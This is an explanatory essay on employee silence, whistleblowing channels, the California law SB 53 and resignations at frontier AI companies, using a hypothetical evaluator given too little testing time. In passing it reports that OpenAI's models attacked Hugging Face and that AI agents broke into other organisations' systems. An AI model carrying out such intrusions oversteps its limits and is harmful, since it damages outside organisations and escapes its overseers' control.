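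### Fear, resignation and loyalty

Suppose the evaluator does get into the launch meeting and says nothing. She may be afraid, thinking that an objection might work but would harm her too much, perhaps by damaging her reputation among colleagues or, where contracts forbid criticism of the company, by losing her money. She may instead be resigned, because she objected to the last two launches without effect. Or she may be loyal to her manager, who fought to get her five days when the product team had offered three, and not want to embarrass him by complaining in front of his superiors.

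These motives call for different responses. A frightened employee needs protection and managers she trusts. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a research review from an American society of workplace psychologists, reports that trust and psychological safety make speaking up seem less risky, while hostile supervisors make it seem riskier. Protection does little for a resigned employee, who needs to see that an earlier warning changed a decision, or at least to hear why it didn't. Daniellou's *Organizational silence is the best enemy of safety*, a note on industrial plants, lists failure to follow up on reports among the causes of silence.

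Loyalty is harder to deal with because it is often admirable. Milliken and colleagues interviewed a woman who would not go over her boss's head because she liked him and thought he would feel she was "snitching". A loyal evaluator would find it easier to speak if every launch meeting began with a list of what the tests had not covered, since reading it out would not mean accusing anyone.

People can also resign themselves so thoroughly that they no longer feel they are holding anything back. In 2001, Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, who studied responses to injustice at work, distinguished employees who suffer in silence but know they could do something about it from those who have accepted the situation and no longer look for alternatives. An anonymous reporting line might reach the first group, but the second would probably not think of using it.

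Some developers keep quiet for none of these reasons. In *This is Just a Prototype*, a study of start-up-like software projects, developers expressed various ethical concerns as their interviews went on, but didn't think these were relevant during development. They felt responsible for finding bugs and keeping to the schedule. Haste can encourage this attitude. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) cites research in which pressure to quickly ship products discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical issues.

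Outsiders can rarely tell which motive keeps an employee silent, and the employee may not be sure either. Interviews may overstate loyalty because it is a more flattering explanation than fear.

### Ten engineers and a threshold

Many people would support an objection but don't want to be the first to raise it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

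Suppose ten engineers all think a launch is wrong, but each will object only after a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so even the two engineers who need only one other person to object first stay silent, and the meeting ends without an objection.

If one engineer's threshold falls from 1 to 0, perhaps because she has just had a good job offer, she objects without waiting for anyone else. Her objection is enough for the engineer whose threshold is still 1, and their two objections are enough for the engineer with a threshold of 2. This continues until the last engineer, who needed nine others, joins in and all ten have objected.

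The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, and the ten engineers are as troubled as they were before. But an executive would see unanimous support for the launch in the first meeting and a revolt in the second. An equally small change would prevent the revolt. If the engineer with a threshold of 1 needed two companions instead, nobody would join the first speaker, who would look like a crank although all nine of her colleagues agreed with her.

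The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He called it "preference falsification" when people express a view in public that differs from their private one. In his version, a person's threshold depends on how strongly she holds her private view, how much it bothers her to hide it and what penalty she expects for revealing it. Hidden doubt can also sustain itself, because an engineer who sees nine calm colleagues may conclude that she is the only one worried.

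Employees sometimes hide their doubts from their bosses but not from their colleagues. Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had kept quiet, 26 believed that others at work knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable about raising it. The threshold model covers this situation too, since ten engineers can know that they all agree and still wait for someone else to speak first.

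The model assumes that everyone sees who has spoken. In a company, people often raise concerns with a manager in private, so the second engineer may never learn that the first objected. The chain also takes time. If each engineer needs a day to hear about the previous objection and decide, only five will have spoken when the evaluator's five days are up.

Thresholds aren't fixed, either. A public reprimand for the first speaker would raise everyone else's threshold, and a good answer to her might remove the objection. The model also gives every speaker equal weight, although one respected senior engineer may persuade more people than five newcomers. And it covers only whether people speak, not whether they are right about the danger or succeed in stopping the launch.

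Nobody can measure people's thresholds beforehand, and most people don't know their own. Afterwards, someone can explain almost any outcome by choosing thresholds that fit it. The example therefore shows how silence could hide unanimous doubt, but it isn't evidence that this happens in any particular company.

The example helps explain why asking individuals to be more ethical may achieve little. Wong and colleagues examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most present ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and offer hardly any guidance on dealing with power at work. They recommend that toolkit designers treat ethics as a problem for collective action. An engineer with a threshold of 1 can fill in a checklist alone and still be waiting for somebody else to speak. The workshops that Rattay and colleagues observed in a European city partly avoided this problem because everyone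 had a turn to speak, so nobody had to volunteer to object.

### How silence changes judgement

The evaluator may leave the launch meeting still sure that the company is making a mistake, though she may not stay sure. Morrison and Milliken describe a salesperson who sees every day that customers dislike a product but feels unable to tell his superiors. Knowing there is a problem but acting as if there isn't makes him anxious. The evaluator could end the same discomfort by speaking up or leaving, but it is easier to decide that five days was probably enough.

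The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people keep their moral standards but avoid applying them to their own conduct. The evaluator might start calling the missing tests "known limitations", which sounds harmless, or remind herself that a rival tested its last model for only three days. She might reason that the company has to launch on time to stay ahead of less careful competitors, or that the decision belongs to the executives and her job is just to report. She could stop following what happens to models after release, and so never learn whether they harmed anyone.

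Bandura and two colleagues tested part of this idea in a 1975 experiment. Students chose the strength of electric shocks to punish other people for poor decisions, though nobody received the shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the level would be an average of several people's choices than when each was solely responsible. A launch decision spreads responsibility in much the same way, although giving a shock in a laboratory differs greatly from keeping quiet in a meeting.

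Bandura's idea is difficult to apply because some of these thoughts may be correct. A company's competitors may be less careful, and its executives do have the final say. An evaluator's change of mind looks more like moral disengagement if it came without new information about the model, or if the evaluator would have rejected the same argument from another company. Even then, the evaluator may have reached a true conclusion for a bad reason.

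Shared responsibility gives her further excuses. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* explains that people who act together tend to play down the ethical side of what each of them does. The problem can arise both after a disaster, when people want to know whom to blame, and before one, when somebody needs to act. Before a launch, the evaluator, the engineers who build the filters and the company's lawyers may all have doubts, and each may reasonably think that one of the others is better placed to object.

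Tricia Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie examined this problem among AI developers in *Excuses, Excuses*. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) summarises four excuses they identified, with a reply to each.

| Excuse | What a developer might say | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | I'm responsible only for the use I intended | Anyone who can foresee a misuse should at least design against it |
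| Ignorance | Nobody can predict how people will use this | Developers choose and organise the data, so they are best placed to anticipate misuse |
| Compulsion | The company told me to do it | Developers still make many choices themselves, such as where to set a threshold in the software |
| Inevitability | Some harm always comes with progress | A harm that people can expect is one they should try to reduce |

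The replies are not equally convincing. The second works well for a system that a company builds for one purpose from data about known people, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model with millions of users, or for a student whose published code ends up with a police force. The reply to compulsion is true but limited, since an engineer who can adjust a setting can't necessarily postpone a launch. It does apply to the evaluator, who writes the report and can state in its first sentence what the five days left untested. If she leaves that out and tells herself she could do nothing, she is wrong.

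Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctorate. In *AI's moral architects*, from Maastricht University, she says that having built only a small piece of a system gives a developer "plausible deniability", which makes it easier to go along. She also describes developers who resist without objecting, by deliberately doing poor work or claiming that a request they consider unethical is technically impossible. This may stop one bad feature, but neither the manager nor the developer's colleagues learn that anyone had a moral objection, so an engineer who is waiting for one other person to speak up stays silent.

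Burned-out employees tend to stay silent more. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people and found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and staying silent or speaking up less. Exhausted people may lack the energy to object, and keeping quiet may itself be exhausting. The correlation can't show which comes first, and the studies covered workers in general, not AI workers specifically.

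### The Google DeepMind essay

Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in 2026 after failing to stop its parent company from making a deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, published under the name TurnTrout, he says nearly all the senior people he asked to act declined. He first campaigned against Google's sales of cloud services to American immigration authorities. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models, which he feared would include autonomous weapons and the mass profiling of civilians.

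In February, Turner was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI when the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop its restrictions on such uses. He asked Stuart Russell, a leader of the association and a long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, to make a statement. Russell told the audience that the association would try to poll its members on supporting Anthropic, if there was time. A show of hands was almost unanimous. According to Turner, the association never held the poll or made a statement.

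More than 250 of Turner's colleagues at Google signed his petition to Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist. Dean also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic at Turner's request. But when Turner suggested over lunch that he should head a new body to review military contracts, Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent his 25-page proposal to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. In April Google signed a deal whose wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons was, by Turner's account, not binding.

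The threshold model fits the behaviour of Turner's ordinary colleagues quite well. He first posted his worries in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 people responded with a heart. Clicking a heart takes much less courage than making a speech, and it shows everyone how many people agree. Turner noted who had responded and approached them privately about the petition, which gathered its signatures within a day or two. He also saw that if several senior people threatened to resign together, Google could break up the group by offering a few of them large bonuses to stay. The rest would then no longer know whom they could count on. He therefore built his plan around Dean alone, whom he thought Google could not risk losing.

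Turner writes that he expected the lunch to come to nothing but thought the odds were good enough to justify trying. For him, the second judgement was whether a small chance of changing the decision was worth the effort.

Morrison and Milliken's theory explains the senior people's silence less well, because it concerns employees who depend on those above them. Russell did not work for Google, and Dean could have found another job easily. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, a shorter version of the essay, Turner writes that "previously fiery advocates seemed frozen silent". He suspects they were partly afraid of the Trump administration, although he admits the answer doesn't seem simple. The fear would have been reasonable, because the government had threatened Anthropic's business, but Turner has no direct evidence of anyone's motives.

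Some of them may have disagreed with Turner. Hassabis had told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that AI companies needed to work with governments. If he believed this, he had no objection to raise. Others may have seen little reason to protest because they believed Google would never sign such a deal, as senior managers repeatedly assured Turner. The association's leaders could cite the two-day deadline as a reason for not speaking up, at least at first, but Turner points out that Google did not sign for another two months.

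People may also have preferred to work in private. Hassabis has argued that being involved lets him help make decisions when safety issues come up, and Turner knew of one senior person who was working hard privately to stop the deal. Turner replies that if anyone as important as Dean had threatened to leave, the contract would contain at least one binding restriction. That inference is weak, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on restrictions and might have refused them to Google whatever Dean did. The contract therefore doesn't show whether anyone tried in private and failed.

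The essay is Turner's account of people who disappointed him, and none of them seems to have published their own. He tells readers that they can't verify what he writes about private conversations and should weigh it accordingly. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary that calls the affair "a cautionary tale", retells Turner's story without adding independent evidence. Turner's concerns were mainly about weapons and surveillance, so people who worry about catastrophic risks from a new model might meet a different response.

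Turner criticised Dean for staying at Google after the deal. Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports. Axios presents the move as part of an upheaval at a company struggling to keep up with its rivals, so there is no reason to read it as a late protest. Several other employees, however, have said publicly that they resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

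## What do formal channels, laws and open letters offer?

Alex Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal with a petition, a lunch and private messages. Frontier AI companies also have official channels for safety concerns, and since January 2026 a California law has protected some of the employees who raise them. The evaluator who got five days instead of three weeks could try several of these routes, but she can't show that a rule was broken, and most of the routes work best for someone who can.

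### OpenAI's reporting channel

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), revised in January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct mostly means breaking the law or company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process, so the evaluator's complaint qualifies.

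Someone at OpenAI who wants to report misconduct, such as a forged test record, can go to her manager, the human resources department, the company's lawyers or an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine if anyone broke a rule. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days.

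OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team, which consults specialists. Compliance tries to establish whether "the right decision makers" are deciding "based on sufficient information", but it doesn't decide whether the model is safe enough. It may take the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the appropriate people are already dealing with a business or policy decision, and take no further action.

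This is more useful to the evaluator than it sounds, because she fears that the executives lack sufficient information and will read too much into her report. Compliance could make sure they know which tests she didn't run. But if they know and still want to launch, the process has worked as intended, even though the decision went against her. OpenAI tells staff that when a decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

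The review may also come too late. OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns, and it promises anonymous reporters only that Compliance will follow up and tell them when the review ends. Even the 30-day deadline for misconduct would fall after her five days of testing, and probably after the launch.

OpenAI's written protection against retaliation is fairly broad. It covers a pattern of deliberately isolating someone for raising a concern, so leaving the evaluator out of early product meetings could break the policy. But she would have to show that her colleagues stopped inviting her because she had raised a concern, and OpenAI doesn't count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation.

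AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, calls OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI a detailed critique of the previous version. But the revised policy had weak competition, since Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025) pointed out in summer 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies.

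### Anthropic's channels

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Reports of violations go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also makes the final decision on releases with the chief executive. He probably understands the policy better than anyone, but a report may concern a decision he helped make. The company's 2024 version of the policy therefore provided a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct.

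According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more soon. Anthropic told the institute that its internal policy protected reports to outside bodies and prohibited retaliation. AIWI examined the part that covers the Responsible Scaling Policy. It welcomed Anthropic's commitment to internal and external compliance reviews, but couldn't tell what legal basis the company had for describing internal reports as protected.

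At Anthropic, the evaluator could post her objection to the forum without accusing anyone. She could use the anonymous channel only if the short testing broke a commitment in the policy, which has had fewer firm commitments since the February 2026 revision.

Most whistleblowers seem to try internal channels before going outside their organisation. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the problem internally. The SEC pays awards only for information that leads to a successful case, so these figures omit people whose employers fixed the problem and people who gave up.

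### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose a great deal of money if they wanted to stay free to criticise it. The company paid staff partly in equity, a financial stake in the business that "vests" in stages as an employee works. Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave. In its exit documents, OpenAI threatened to take it from former employees who did not sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, such an agreement can stop someone from criticising a launch even when she uses only public information.

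Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, which banned disparagement of the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox reported the agreement's terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it to do so embarrassed him. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on disparagement.

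In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators. They also alleged that the agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in his company's severance agreements too. He said they had never been tied to vested equity and that the company was removing them.

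Public embarrassment changed OpenAI's terms much faster than any law could have. But the change mainly helped people who had left or were about to leave. An employee who wants to stay may still keep quiet to protect her unvested equity, which she would lose if the company fired her.

### California's SB 53

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further at companies that train the most powerful AI models. It protects two kinds of report, and the table shows how each applies to the evaluator.

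| | Report of a catastrophic danger | Report of a violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "Covered" employees, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
| What she needs reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety | The company has broken one of the law's requirements, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risks |
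| Example | Her tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company plans to release it anyway | The company publishes a claim that it tested the final model fully, when she knows it didn't |

The law, whose text FindLaw reproduces, protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or the general public. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month on the investigation. The company's directors, except any accused in a report, must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter.

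If the company punishes the evaluator and she sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This rule matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. When OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who had opposed an "adult mode", it gave an unrelated reason that outsiders couldn't check. The rule would help an employee in such a case only if the law covered the concern she raised.

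The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

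The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees will find this threshold hard to calculate. Suppose the evaluator believes there is a one in a thousand chance that the model will help someone kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the law doesn't define how likely a harm must be to count as "material". A model certain to kill 40 people and injure nobody else would fall below the threshold unless it also did enormous damage to property.

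Contractors and outside testing organisations have no clear protection either, although companies rely on both for safety evaluations. Critics disagree about what damages employees could recover for retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law leaves out compensatory and punitive damages and will make litigation slow and expensive. The Institute for Law & AI expects that employees could claim damages under California's general labour law. It is more worried about the fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

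As a tester, the evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, but she lacks evidence of a "specific and substantial danger". Five days of tests found no dangerous ability, and she has only a reason to distrust that result. If she reported a danger anyway, the attorney general would have no clear mandate to intervene unless the company had also broken the law.

She might do better to report a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If her company's framework promises that testers will repeat the tests on the final version of each model, skipping them is a violation she can report. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, five days may be enough, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

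Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* observes that the law puts a much greater moral responsibility on employees to disclose risks. The evaluator could once tell herself that reporting was too dangerous. Now that she has some protection, she may blame herself more if she stays silent. Jameton would say that the law has weakened an institutional constraint, but it does little about internal ones such as self-doubt.

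### Europe and the proposed federal law

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A worker can report to her employer, a national authority or the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers more people than SB 53. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders, among others. It also protects good-faith reports when it is unclear whether the company has complied with the law.

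That could help an evaluator in Paris or Dublin. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. She could argue in good faith that five days fell short of this, and the AI Office could ask the company for its records. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same report, but it is doubtful whether European law would protect her job.

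Under the directive, people who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The evaluator's worry that a danger might have gone unnoticed would probably not qualify.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far and note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades. They are advocates, and Koch founded AIWI, but they also argue that the bill leaves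 significant gaps.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating the defence bill by early November, after a vote to start failed in July.

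Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won both houses in November, but the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House proposal that would replace California's frontier safety law with federal rules. It isn't clear whether the law's whistleblower protections would survive.

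### Two open letters

In June 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

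The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested equity because of such criticism. They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They should let staff discuss risks in public as long as the staff protect trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

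OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared. It now has an anonymous reporting line run by its own Compliance team, but the signatories wanted reports to reach independent experts as well. SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the authorities. The signatories got almost nothing on their last request, since OpenAI's policy still lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It is unclear how much of this progress the letter caused, because press coverage of Kokotajlo's equity was already pressuring the company.

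Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a familiar cycle at technology companies. Executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team, its idealistic members go public, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The signatories asked for a right to speak, which doesn't prevent executives from losing interest in a team or breaking it up.

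More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter about the speed of AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. An employee who signs alongside a thousand others, with her employer's approval, risks far less than the 13 did. In the threshold model, even someone who needs hundreds of others to speak first could have signed.

That approval makes the letter harder to interpret. Both companies later delayed some of their work, but OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face the same month, which gave executives reasons apart from the letter to slow down. An endorsement also requires little of a company until it has to give something up. Executives can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse one evaluator her three weeks as long as their rivals keep going.

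Individual employees can attract attention as well. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, publicly accused the company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, wrote that Coxon was right. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that more lawmakers responded than after earlier warnings from AI staff. But these lawmakers had also just heard about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, and six House members had proposed mandatory safety audits in July, so the warnings probably added to existing pressure.

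### Unions and elected representatives

Unlike a petition, which ends when the company answers it, a union can keep negotiating. Google's employees have tried both. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2021 some of its staff founded the Alphabet Workers Union, which also admits contractors. The union has campaigned on ethical questions as well as pay, but it organised without the formal recognition that would oblige Google to bargain.

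In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's military ties and to its decision to drop a pledge not to use AI for weapons. Google still signed its Pentagon deal a year later. These campaigns concerned military use, where staff can name a customer and demand that the company refuse it. Union members would find it harder to agree on how many days of testing a model needs.

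American law also limits what a union could demand. Employers have to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over basic business decisions such as which products to sell. The evaluator's union could negotiate over her late nights before a launch, and perhaps over her right to refuse to sign a report, but it couldn't force the company to discuss the launch date.

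A union contract could still protect her where SB 53 doesn't. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including an unwelcome opinion. Union contracts usually require just cause for dismissal. If the company fired her for arguing about the five days, it would have to justify the dismissal to an arbitrator, and she wouldn't need to prove that the model was dangerous.

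Elected representatives could also help with the problem of who speaks first. A representative can tell executives, without naming anyone, that several evaluators think the testing is too short. Speaking up is her job, so she doesn't have to wait for others to go first. German law goes further and gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. These boards appoint and oversee the executives, but they don't normally decide when to launch a product.

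### When nobody has broken a rule

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety disputes private and leave the decision to executives. An evaluator's full records may explain how to get dangerous help from a model, so publishing them could cause the harm she wants to prevent. They may also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in the company's security. Executives also have to weigh more than the one risk an evaluator knows well.

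If every evaluator could veto a launch, even a low rate of mistaken objections could block many safe models. Suppose ten evaluators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, and their errors are independent. The chance that none of them objects is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the company would block about 65 per cent of its safe launches. Real evaluators share information, so their errors would overlap and the figure would be lower, but someone would still have to make the final decision when they disagreed.

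These are strong arguments against giving each evaluator a veto or letting her publish her test records, but they don't justify keeping the reporting policy secret. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic both said they had policies they did not publish. An employee can't judge how safe a channel is until she has read its rules, and outsiders can't warn her about flaws in rules they can't read. The executives' right to decide also doesn't excuse them from giving her their reasons.

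The evaluator's options depend on whether an investigator can compare what happened with a written rule, and have little to do with how worried she is. If someone deletes the list of missing tests from her report and the company then tells the public that its testing was complete, she can report a misleading statement under SB 53. If the company's framework requires a third week of testing, she can report a violation. If a manager punishes her for asking questions, she can complain of retaliation.

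As the case stands, her report is accurate, the executives have read it, and the framework lets them decide how long testing lasts. They think five days is enough for a model so similar to the last one, and she doesn't. Compliance can confirm that the right people made the decision, and the attorney general has no violation to investigate. An open letter might change next year's rules, but it won't delay this launch. She still has to sign the report, refuse to sign it, or leave.

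## When do people leave, and does leaving help?

If the evaluator resigns rather than sign her report, the model will probably still be released on the announced date. Her manager will hire someone else to run the next tests, and colleagues who share her concerns will lose an ally. She may still be right to leave. Some people at AI companies who share her view of the danger have left, while others have stayed.

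### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain to the people in charge, which he called voice. Exit is simpler, because a customer can change brands without explaining why, whereas complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain first.

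Hirschman started by asking why the Nigerian railways ran badly when competition from lorries for freight should have forced them to improve. He argued that the customers with the most reason to complain had switched to lorries, so the managers lost their most demanding critics just when they needed them. The railways could manage without those customers' money because the state covered the losses.

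The same could happen at an AI company whose most worried employees leave. But Hirschman also thought that the possibility of exit makes voice effective, since a manager listens more carefully to someone who might leave. He thought voice works best when people can leave but don't do so at the first disappointment. AI researchers tend to have other job offers, which makes their threats to leave credible but also makes it tempting to leave without first arguing for change.

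Hirschman also noticed that some organisations are impossible to leave completely. A parent who moves her child from a bad state school to a private one still has to live among people whom the state school taught badly. Similarly, an engineer who thinks AI might kill everyone is no safer after she resigns, though she has stopped helping to build it and can go on objecting from outside. Hirschman saw that people can also stay in such organisations too long, because the worse the organisation gets, the more harm they fear will follow if they leave.

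### Distress and departure in hospitals

Most of the evidence that moral distress makes people leave comes from hospitals, and most of it concerns people who are only thinking about leaving. In 2019, Epstein and colleagues tested their 27-item measure of moral distress on 653 healthcare staff. Those considering leaving their posts scored 168 on average, out of a possible 432, while the others scored 94. The gap is large, at slightly more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) among the staff who weren't considering leaving. However, the questionnaire asks whether people are considering leaving because of moral distress. A nurse who wants to leave for better pay should answer no, so the wording produces part of the gap.

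Fewer researchers have asked about actual departures. In *Development and Evaluation of a Moral Distress Scale* (2001), Mary Corley and colleagues found that 15 per cent of 214 nurses had at some time resigned from a job because of moral distress. They relied on the nurses' memories and their own explanations for leaving. They also surveyed only working nurses, which excluded anyone who had left the profession, so the true share could be higher.

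A survey that measures distress and intention to leave at the same time can't show which came first. A nurse who has already decided to leave may remember the past year with more anger than she felt at the time. In the Toronto hospital study, Maunder and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring the moral distress of 213 staff and asking nine months later whether they were considering leaving. The more distressed staff were more likely to be considering it. But a ward can be short of nurses for months, which could explain both the earlier distress and the later thoughts of leaving.

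Many people who intend to leave never do. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined studies of workers in many occupations and found a correlation of about 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting. Differences in intention therefore account for only about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in who leaves. Some people stay because of a mortgage or a better manager, and others who had no plans to leave accept an unexpected job offer.

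The same caution applies to what AI researchers say they would do. *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* summarises a survey of 534 machine-learning researchers, 31 per cent of whom said they would resign if their job required them to work on AI-driven weapons, but they could say this without giving anything up. More than 250 Google employees had petitioned against the company's Pentagon deal by the time it was signed in 2026, yet only a handful are known to have resigned in protest. Others may have left quietly, and most of those who stayed probably never had to work on a weapon.

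Hospital staff who feel more moral distress are clearly more likely to want to leave, but nobody knows how many people actually leave because of it, either in hospitals or at AI companies. To find out, researchers would have to measure employees' distress repeatedly and then check personnel records to see who left.

### Five public resignations

People who resign publicly at least give their reasons. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists twelve departures from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2021, counting the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic as one. Eight were from OpenAI in 2024, four of them between 14 May and 5 June. Those four people may have encouraged one another, but they were also reacting to the same events at the company.

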